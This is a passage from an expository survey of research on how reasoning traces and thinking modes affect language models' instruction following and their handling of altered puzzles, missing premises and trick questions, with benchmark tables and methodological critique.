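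A model can solve a mathematics problem correctly and still break an instruction about the layout of its answer. It can also break an instruction it understands. A model that leaves out commas as instructed when it answers directly, but uses them after writing a reasoning trace, was evidently able to follow the rule. Researchers find such cases by giving a model the same prompts with and without reasoning.

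### Prompting ordinary models to reason

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A program checks every constraint. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, so a model that fails one step automatically fails the steps that build on it. Another language model does part of the scoring for ComplexBench.

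Li and colleagues made ordinary models reason by telling them to use the heading "THINK:" to think step by step about the constraints, and then respond under "ANSWER:". They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its built-in thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the percentage of constraints met.

| Model | Source of the reasoning | IFEval, without | IFEval, with | ComplexBench, without | ComplexBench, with |
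|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | prompt | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | prompt | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompt | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | prompt | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | built-in thinking | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | separate reasoning model | 85.2 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

The large drops came from ordinary models prompted to reason, while models trained to reason lost less. Llama 3 8B lost 16.2 points on IFEval when prompted to reason, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 with built-in thinking. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, though the two were trained differently. Mixtral was the only model that improved on IFEval. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with reasoning, though some lost less than a point.

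### Where reasoning helped and where it hurt

Li and colleagues read the responses to all the IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 ComplexBench prompts. Most cases where reasoning changed the result fell into four patterns, two where reasoning helped and two where it hurt. Li and colleagues illustrated each pattern with a pair of responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Reasoning sometimes helped the model keep to a required structure. In one example, the model had to repeat the request and then give a name for a new fashion company in double angle brackets. It skipped the repetition when it answered without reasoning, but followed both instructions when it reasoned first. However, it settled on "Cipher" in its reasoning trace and then proposed "Thread" in its answer.

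Reasoning also helped with exact wording that goes against habit. For another prompt, the model had to end a cover letter with a given phrase and phone number, with nothing after them. It added a full stop after the number when it answered directly, but not when it reasoned.

In the first harmful pattern, the model concentrates on content and neglects a mechanical rule, for example by exceeding a word limit or using capitals in a lowercase-only text. Li and colleagues' example is a hotel advertisement that had to contain no commas and begin by repeating "the exact entire request above". The response without reasoning copied the request only up to the sentence that asked for the copy. The response with reasoning also copied that sentence, which contains a comma, and so broke the rule. The advertisement itself had no commas, and the model had noted the ban in its reasoning, so this looks more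 like a copying mistake than neglect of the rule.

The second harmful pattern is adding something meant to be helpful, such as an English translation in a response that should be entirely in another language. In the example, the task is to write a haiku in Italian with at least four *n*s and no commas. The haiku Claude wrote after reasoning meets all three requirements. The only commas are in its reasoning trace, but Li and colleagues still marked the response as a failure.

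That example raises a doubt about the main results. Li and colleagues say they scored only the answer, but in this case the score evidently covered the trace too. If this happened often, much of the drop could be an artefact of the scoring, because almost any trace in ordinary English breaks a ban on commas or capital letters. It's unclear how many responses this affected.

Following instructions in the reasoning trace is a separate issue from following them in the final answer, which is all that matters to most users. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open-weight models instructions about how to reason, and even the best model followed them in fewer than a quarter of its traces.

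### Measuring attention to the constraint

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly a model's attention was directed at the constraint while it wrote the answer. Whenever a language model writes a token, each of its layers distributes attention over the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. They had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, then calculated:

a(j, l, t) = the attention that layer l gives to prompt token j when the model writes token t

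α(l, t) = the average of a(j, l, t) over all the constraint tokens j

β(l) = the average of α(l, t) over all the tokens t in the answer

Δβ = β(l) without reasoning − β(l) with reasoning

A positive Δβ means the constraint received less attention after reasoning, which Li and colleagues found in most cases. On average, attention dropped more when reasoning made the response worse than when it improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. They report these layer-by-layer results for two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

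Some drop in attention to the constraint is inevitable as the trace grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens, each token would get 1 per cent. After a trace of 300 tokens, each would get 0.25 per cent, even if the model used the constraint just as well as before. The measure also counts only attention to the constraint's original wording in the prompt. If a model had copied "no commas" into its trace, it could attend to the copy instead, and the measure would record this as lost attention.

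The difference in attention between good and bad outcomes is more informative because both groups include a reasoning trace, but it is still a correlation. Low attention might cause a model to break a constraint, or some constraints might be both harder to obey and less likely to attract attention. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to artificially raise attention to the constraint and check whether the model obeyed it more often.

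Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a reasoning trace and how much reasoning helped or hurt. Across 13 models on IFEval, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15.

### Constraints on mathematics problems

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, reached the opposite conclusion about length. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds constraints to mathematics problems that range from school arithmetic to AIME questions. It has 15 constraints of four kinds:

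- length, such as a maximum number of words
- vocabulary and language, such as a required keyword or an answer entirely in Chinese
- format, such as exactly three bullet points or no commas
- openings and endings, such as a fixed closing phrase.

A third of the 420 prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. Fu and colleagues scored each response in two ways:

hard accuracy = 1 if the response meets every constraint, and otherwise 0

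soft accuracy = the number of constraints met ÷ the number of constraints in the prompt

A response that meets two of three constraints has a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67. A separate score records whether the mathematical answer is right.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7 per cent of its responses. Size did not reliably predict performance, as the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.4 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 44.0. Models were much better at following the same kinds of constraint on easy problems. Qwen3-32B met every constraint in 73.3 per cent of its responses to GSM8K's school problems, but only 18.3 per cent on AIME. The constraints also made most models worse at the mathematics. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 71.4 to 64.3 per cent.

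When Fu and colleagues grouped the responses of three models by trace length, those with longer traces met fewer constraints. This doesn't show that the longer traces caused the failures, because harder problems produce longer traces and the models also followed instructions less well on harder problems. The 16,384-token cap on responses could also have contributed, since a model that reached it while still reasoning could not have ended with the required phrase. Li and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing each response with the same model's direct response to the same prompt, which may be why they found no such trend. Their traces were also mostly far shorter, so both results could be right.

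Two further experiments deliberately changed the length of the reasoning traces. In the first, Fu and colleagues used budget forcing to lengthen the traces of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. The extra text must have caused the decline, though the inserted "Wait" may have contributed as well as the length. The test covered one very small model and 90 problems.

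In the second experiment, they trained the same model further by reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward, so the model learned to be brief when the limit was low.

| Training | Hard accuracy (%) | Soft accuracy (%) | Mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| Limit of 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
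| Limit of 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

Soft accuracy fell with each increase in the limit, while mathematical ability mostly rose. The effect on instruction following was small, as hard accuracy differed by 20 out of 420 prompts between the shortest and longest limits, and the model followed instructions badly under every limit. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace puts too much distance between the constraint and the answer, and repeating the constraint at the end of the trace did raise compliance.

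Training to reason can also weaken instruction following, regardless of how long a particular trace is. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces from a larger model, and its hard accuracy on MathIF fell from 16.0 to 7.9 per cent while its average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 23.1. They also used IFEval to compare existing reasoning models with the instruction-following models they were built from, counting a prompt as passed only if the response met all its constraints. The DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 78.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 90.4 for the original, and s1 passed 58.0 per cent, compared with 81.0 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

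Those drops are far larger than the ones Li and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. s1's training on reasoning traces may have overwritten some of what the original model had learned about following instructions, while Anthropic and DeepSeek trained their models on much more than reasoning problems. Models that can answer with thinking on or off avoid this problem.

### The same model with thinking on and off

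In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested nine such models, five from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and four from Tencent's Hunyuan family. Each answered the IFEval prompts in both modes. Senthil Kumar removed the trace before scoring, which avoids the problem with the Italian haiku. A response counted as a pass only if it met every constraint. In the table, "changed result" is the share of prompts that a model passed in one mode and failed in the other.

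| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Changed result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 73.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 11.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1 | 49.7 | 24.4 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4 | 64.7 | 21.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4 | 63.4 | 23.5 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 18.9 |

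All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with thinking on, and three of the four Hunyuan models did slightly better. Turning thinking on changed Qwen3-14B's result on about 55 of 541 prompts, for a net loss of three. Some of those changes may mean little, since even a trivial change to a prompt can alter a response, and Senthil Kumar didn't measure how many results would change for that reason alone.

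Thinking helped with constraints that require planning or counting across the whole response, such as a word count or the number of times a letter appears, but hurt with constraints that a single slip can break, such as a ban on commas, all-lowercase text or an exact closing phrase. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing which constraints Qwen3 got better or worse at, so the split in Qwen3's results partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The four Hunyuan models are a fairer test because their results weren't used to form the groups. With thinking on, all four improved on the planning group, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on the exact-form group, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

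This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' two examples of helpful reasoning. Repeating a request word for word and ending on an exact phrase both belong to the group of instructions that models followed less well after reasoning in Senthil Kumar's tests. Reasoning can help or hurt in individual cases, so the averages are the better guide.

Thinking seems to break exact-form constraints mostly by making final answers longer. It raised the average length of Qwen3's final answers by between 11 and 67 words, depending on the model, and each extra word is another chance to use a forbidden comma or capital letter. Across the Qwen3 models, thinking lowered the pass rate for these constraints by 8.5 points. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the answer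 most, so it may understate the effect. Longer reasoning traces went with slightly more success on these constraints.

The reasoning traces were often about the right instruction, even when the answer broke it. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score how closely each trace matched the wording of the constraint. Among the planning constraints, the closest matches were in the 39 cases where a model followed the constraint without thinking but broke it with thinking.

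Senthil Kumar didn't run the prefix test on these traces, but did examine an earlier stage by copying internal activity from the successful mode into the failing one while the model read the prompt. For 52 per cent of the exact-form failures and 31 per cent of the planning failures, at least one copy repaired the error. Each failure had dozens of chances to be repaired, because the copying covered one layer and component at a time, but the result still suggests that some of the difference between the modes exists before the model writes any reasoning.

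### Newer models and harder instructions

Thinking still makes 2026 models worse at following instructions on some benchmarks, but on others it makes no difference or helps. The clearest gain is in *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), which placed one to three checkable constraints in conversations of four to ten user turns and scored the final response. Qwen3.5 27B passed 37.6 per cent of tasks with reasoning and 22.3 per cent without it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking on, passed 48.4 per cent.

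Models struggled mainly because they had to meet several constraints at once. With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as they did with one. Models followed constraints from early in a conversation at least as well as recent ones, which is some evidence that distance from the instruction isn't the main problem.

Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model of the same size, gave nearly the opposite result on Multi-IF, a benchmark that extends IFEval prompts to three turns in several languages. In tests with *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating conversation, turning on thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 67.2 to 51.5. Gemma-4-31B's score fell by 1.5 points, within the margin of error.

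The toolkit's output limit may explain much of Qwen's drop. With thinking on, a model had 4,096 tokens per turn for its trace and answer together, so a trace that used them all would have left no answer to score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader on ComplexIF, scored only about 34 on Multi-IF under the toolkit's even lower standard limit. The type of constraint may also matter. Many constraints in ComplexIF involve counting, such as using each of several keywords a set number of times, and Senthil Kumar found that thinking helped with such tasks.

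Thinking also helped a little with the kind of instructions a business might give a chatbot. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 600 support queries with rules about tone, format and permitted topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 instructions without thinking and 1,094 with it, or 9 per cent fewer. GPT-5 at medium effort broke the fewest, at 660. Claude Sonnet 4 broke 731 without thinking, far fewer than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which broke 1,061. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge and may have been lenient towards its own responses.

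Thinking still did some harm in October 2026 on operations with individual characters, which are closer to alphabetical sorting. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma-4-31B scored about the same in both modes on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly.

Leading models now meet most checkable constraints in a single prompt. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard with 58 constraints that are newer than IFEval's, Grok 4.3 at medium effort had the top score in November 2026, at 83.3 per cent. But the leaderboard does not compare scores for the same leading model with thinking on and off, and the studies that do make this comparison mostly used small and mid-sized open-weight models. It is therefore unclear whether thinking still makes the largest models more likely to break an instruction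 as simple as "no commas".

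## Replacing the question asked with a familiar one

A model can also drop a condition of the problem itself by solving a better-known problem that lacks it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a puzzle about breeding rabbits. In the original, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8). The paper's version starts with a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, so there is only ever one pair. A model without a long reasoning trace got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

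Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity. They distinguish it from misreading because the model understands the condition before overriding it. DeepSeek-r1 similarly stated that number words needed lexicographic order, then sorted them by value. Other models made a similar error when they applied famous paradoxes to Gema and colleagues' easy questions.

### Building the altered problems

Jang and colleagues' test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To make the mathematics problems, they had GPT-4o-mini write five altered versions of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. A stronger model, o4-mini, solved every version and checked that it was valid, solvable and different from the original in its solution or answer. A person with mathematical expertise then reviewed those that passed, which left 84 of the 1,100 versions.

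In one original problem, two runners race six times, and each runner's chance of winning depends on who won the previous race. The altered version has a single race, states that Zou wins it, and asks for the probability that Zou wins exactly one race, which is 1. The puzzles are variations on ten well-known ideas. One asks which of 12 coins is heavier after stating that all are identical, and another asks how to measure three gallons of water with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon one.

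Some errors got past the checks. Jang and colleagues present six of the mathematics problems as samples, and two have wrong reference answers. One asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2. The reference answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (a × b × c − d × e × f) ÷ (g × h × i), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The reference answer is 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is 6/504, or 1/84. A third sample asks for a least value that doesn't exist.

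Such errors could make long reasoning look worse than it is. A model that checks its answer is more likely to find the zero denominator, reject −1 and be marked wrong.

### Short against long reasoning

Jang and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a partner that writes much less. Some pairs are the same model with thinking on and off, and others are two separate models. They prompted every model to reason step by step, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

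| Models | Puzzles, short | Puzzles, long | AIME, short | AIME, long | MATH-500, short | MATH-500, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, off and on | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 |
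| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 47.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 34.8 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 30 points lower on the puzzles and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. QwQ-32B scored 8 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B. On the mathematics, scores were lower with longer reasoning in every comparison, but many of the gaps are smaller than the margins of error, which are mostly between 5 and 8 points. Only Qwen3 had large, consistent losses, so a long trace doesn't necessarily produce this failure.

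Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 26.5 to 38.5 per cent on the altered MATH-500 problems and from 19.1 to 22.8 per cent on the altered AIME problems. Qwen3-32B, in contrast, did better when Jang and colleagues cut its reasoning short.

### Measuring understanding and drift

A wrong answer could mean that the model never understood the altered condition. To exclude such cases, Jang and colleagues also calculated a restricted score:

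restricted score = correct attempts that show understanding ÷ all attempts that show understanding

GPT-4o-mini judged understanding by comparing the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the reference solution, and accepted the response if any of its steps were similar. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B's restricted score was 74.3 per cent with thinking off and 38.3 per cent with it on. QwQ-32B no longer led Qwen2.5-32B, scoring 39.1 per cent against 40.9 per cent.

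This restriction probably favours short responses. Fifteen paragraphs may contain all of a short solution, and a correct solution is likely to resemble the reference. The judge would then tend to discard wrong attempts, which raises the score of those that remain. In a long trace, 15 paragraphs cover only the opening. The restriction added 10.7 points to Qwen2.5-32B's score and 0.7 to QwQ-32B's, so the unrestricted scores are the safer comparison.

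The contamination ratio measures how much of a trace resembles the solution to the original problem:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one ÷ all paragraphs

The distances come from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. If 12 of a trace's 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 60 per cent. Ratios up to about 40 per cent made little difference to the restricted score, but above that the score fell sharply. When the reasoning models answered wrongly, the ratio tended to rise as the trace went on.

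One would expect that pattern if the models gradually drifted back to the familiar problem. But the ratio doesn't show whether a model is using a method or only discussing it. A paragraph explaining why the rabbits don't follow the Fibonacci sequence may still be closer to the Fibonacci solution than to the short statement that one infertile pair stays one pair.

### Three ways to lose a condition

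Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the traces. In interpretation overload, the model considers several readings of a plain condition and switches between them. In input distrust, it assumes that the user made a typing or translation error. One puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In partial instruction attention, the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

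A question that differs from a famous problem by one strange word may contain a mistake, so distrusting the wording is sometimes reasonable. A sensible reply would then answer the question as written and mention the suspected error. Answering a different question without saying so fails any user who meant what they wrote.

To test how much of the failure came from such suspicions, Jang and colleagues inserted into Qwen3-32B's response a statement that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. They wrote three versions of the statement, based on the three patterns.

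| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME (%) | Altered MATH-500 (%) | Original AIME (%) | Original MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 29.6 | 30.6 | 72.8 | 85.5 |
| First version | 42.7 | 40.5 | 75.7 | 85.5 |
| Second version | 37.5 | 37.0 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Third version | 36.0 | 32.0 | 69.9 | 87.0 |

Every version raised both scores on the altered problems. The first brought the altered AIME score almost up to the 43.4 per cent that Qwen3-32B reached with thinking off, and closed 60 per cent of the gap on MATH-500. The rigidity did persist, as Jang and colleagues emphasise, but these figures suggest that distrust accounted for a good part of it. The estimate is rough because there are only 34 altered AIME problems, and because the statement also told the model to obey the instructions, which could help even a model that suspected no typo.

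### Famous puzzles without the difficulty

Malek and colleagues made a similar test by hand. They changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, after which every chameleon is maroon.

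| Model | Reasoning model | Original puzzles (%) | Unpuzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | no | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| o1 | yes | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | yes | 87.6 | 74.2 |

All the models did worse on the easier questions. To test whether the familiar wording was responsible, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. Every model improved, GPT-4o from 33 to 52 per cent and o3 from 75 to 80. So the models could often do the reasoning but failed to apply it when the text resembled a puzzle they had seen.

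Sometimes a model gave the old solution. GPT-4o got 31 of the 97 unpuzzles wrong this way, and o1 got 22 wrong. On the chameleon problem, o1 went through the original proof of impossibility, found that it no longer worked, and correctly concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon, but didn't describe how.

The reasoning models did best here, which seems to contradict ReasoningTrap, but they were also mostly newer and stronger models. The closest comparison is between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, which scored 53 and 36 per cent on the 64 unpuzzles. The Thinking version also scored lower on the reworded questions, at 48 per cent against 70, so most of its deficit was not due to familiar wording.

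Later models still have this weakness, even without a long reasoning trace. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with thinking off, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

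The models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones, which had no trick. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent of the real ones. To test memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version.

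Each of these answers came with only a one-sentence explanation, so long reasoning can't be the source of the confusion. But ReasoningTrap's results for Qwen3 suggest that long reasoning can make it worse.

### Questions with a missing premise

A model may also supply a condition that the question lacks. DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens on the question "What is the value of a?", which has no answer without more information, and then replied that a is 2. The example comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, who made four sets of unanswerable questions:

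- 50 formulas with undefined variables
- 300 school problems paired with the wrong question, such as a story about cookies that ends by asking about pencils
- 582 GSM8K problems with one necessary number removed
- 58 MATH-500 problems with one necessary condition removed.

They counted a response as correct if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The results on the GSM8K problems were:

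| Model | Reasoning model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Declined or asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| o1 | yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The two ordinary models gave short answers and noticed the missing premise a little less than half the time. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini wrote much more when a premise was missing and noticed the gap less often. o1 also wrote more, but noticed the gap more often than either ordinary model. DeepSeek-R1 did decline 84.3 per cent of the problems with the wrong question attached, where the mismatch was obvious.

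Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read DeepSeek-R1's traces step by step, and 95.5 per cent of those for the incomplete GSM8K problems contained some doubt that the problem was solvable. The first doubt came at the second step on average. The model then reread the question, guessed what the user meant and usually produced an answer. This resembles the rabbit case, in which the model registered the condition but didn't act on it. The 95.5 per cent figure overstates how well the model recognised unsolvable problems, though, because any passing doubt counted, and a model that expressed doubt about every problem would also score close to 100 per cent.

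A model can learn this habit from a few examples. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formulas with undefined variables. On incomplete GSM8K problems, its average response then grew from 262 to 2,447 tokens, and the share of problems it declined to answer fell from 34.0 to 5.2 per cent. Its accuracy on complete problems hardly changed.

### When the quick answer is wrong

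On some easy questions, the familiar problem immediately leads the model to a bad answer, and the model needs to check it. The best-known example began as a Mastodon post in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told the poster to walk. They had answered the more common question of whether 50 metres is a reasonable distance to walk.

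Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, requiring each to choose one option and give a reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes questions of this kind among its 100 brainteasers, five in each of 20 categories. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Eight models averaged 40 per cent on this category, and GPT-4o got every question in it wrong.

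Thinking raised overall scores only slightly, from 77.3 to 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7 to 74.0 for GPT-5.4. Both gained most on questions about what a speaker really wants, but GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions with a trick in the wording. Tang attributes the losses to models replacing a correct first answer with a wrong one as they reason. The samples are too small to support much. Tang describes ten runs per question but gives a total of 300 responses per model, which implies three runs, or 15 responses per category. GPT-5.4's loss on physics would then be four responses.

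A model that answers "drive" may not have thought about the car either. It may just prefer driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each question with a version in which one small change removes the hidden condition. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. They calculated:

selectivity = share of cautious answers when the condition applies − share of cautious answers when it doesn't

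The cautious answer is the one that respects the hidden condition, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always gives it scores 100 per cent on the first version of each question and has a selectivity of zero. The results for 100 pairs, with models as they were in July 2026, include these:

| Model | Cautious, condition applies (%) | Cautious, condition removed (%) | Selectivity (points) |
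|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61.0 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it often acted on conditions that weren't there, and GPT-5.4 did so even more often. The human figures slightly overstate people's performance because Li, Zhang and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

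The ten models still did worst on questions in which an object must be at the destination, answering 73 per cent correctly, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for the other kinds of hidden condition. When the task was to have new tyres fitted across the street, only 46 per cent of the answers were to drive the car there.

DeepSeek R1, the second-best model in the table, always writes a long trace, which suggests that a model can reason at length and still spot hidden conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues also asked four models to think step by step, which changed selectivity by no more than 1.3 points in any of them. Some of those models probably reasoned without being asked, so this is a weak test of whether thinking helps.

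Newer models still make this mistake on harder versions. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated but contain numbers that make them look like calculation problems, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models and avoided the mistake 54.8 per cent of the time, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. These rates are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong reasoning model failed them.

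In many of the failures, the model was able to identify the problem. GLM-5.1 pointed it out but went ahead with the impossible request anyway in 44.0 per cent of its responses, and avoided the trap in only 27.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked the models about the impossible step without the surrounding task. All four answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

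## Explanations of why longer thinking can do harm

In many of the failures described so far, the model could do the task. It stated the sorting rule, counted the two pieces of fruit or pointed out the impossible step, and then gave a wrong answer. There are at least six explanations of how more thinking could lead to this, and several can be true at once. Some explain why traces run long and others why answers get worse, and papers on overthinking often measure only one of the two.

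### Distance from the instruction

As a reasoning trace grows, the user's instruction gets further from the answer and competes with more text for the model's attention. If distance causes the harm, meaningless filler of the same length should be just as harmful, and repeating the instruction just before the answer should undo the harm.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested the effect of filler in a related setting, where a model has to work out a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Models often do worse at this when they reason first. When they wrote filler instead of reasoning, their performance still generally fell as the examples got further from the answer. But distance did not explain the whole loss, so the content of the reasoning must also have lowered performance.

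*Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute article by Tong and Çakar, makes a similar argument about logic problems. On a dataset of more than 23 million logic statements, reasoning traces helped when the problems were varied and took only a few steps each. When the problems had little variety and needed many steps, models that answered directly did better by as much as 50 percentage points. Tong and Çakar theorize that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer. The underlying paper of the same title used models that learned from fixed worked traces, without the reinforcement learning that shapes most reasoning models. The harm also appeared on problems with long solutions, so it is weak evidence about simple tasks.

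Longer traces may do harm by putting more distance between the instruction and the answer. For simple instructions, the best evidence for this is still Fu and colleagues' finding that models followed a constraint more often when it was repeated at the end of the trace. However, models often repeat the instruction unprompted. DeepSeek-r1 wrote in its trace that number words needed lexicographic order, which put the rule closer to the answer, but it still sorted some lists by value. Li and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a trace's length and how much it harmed instruction following. Distance may matter for very long traces, but it doesn't explain these results.

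### The pull of a familiar meaning or method

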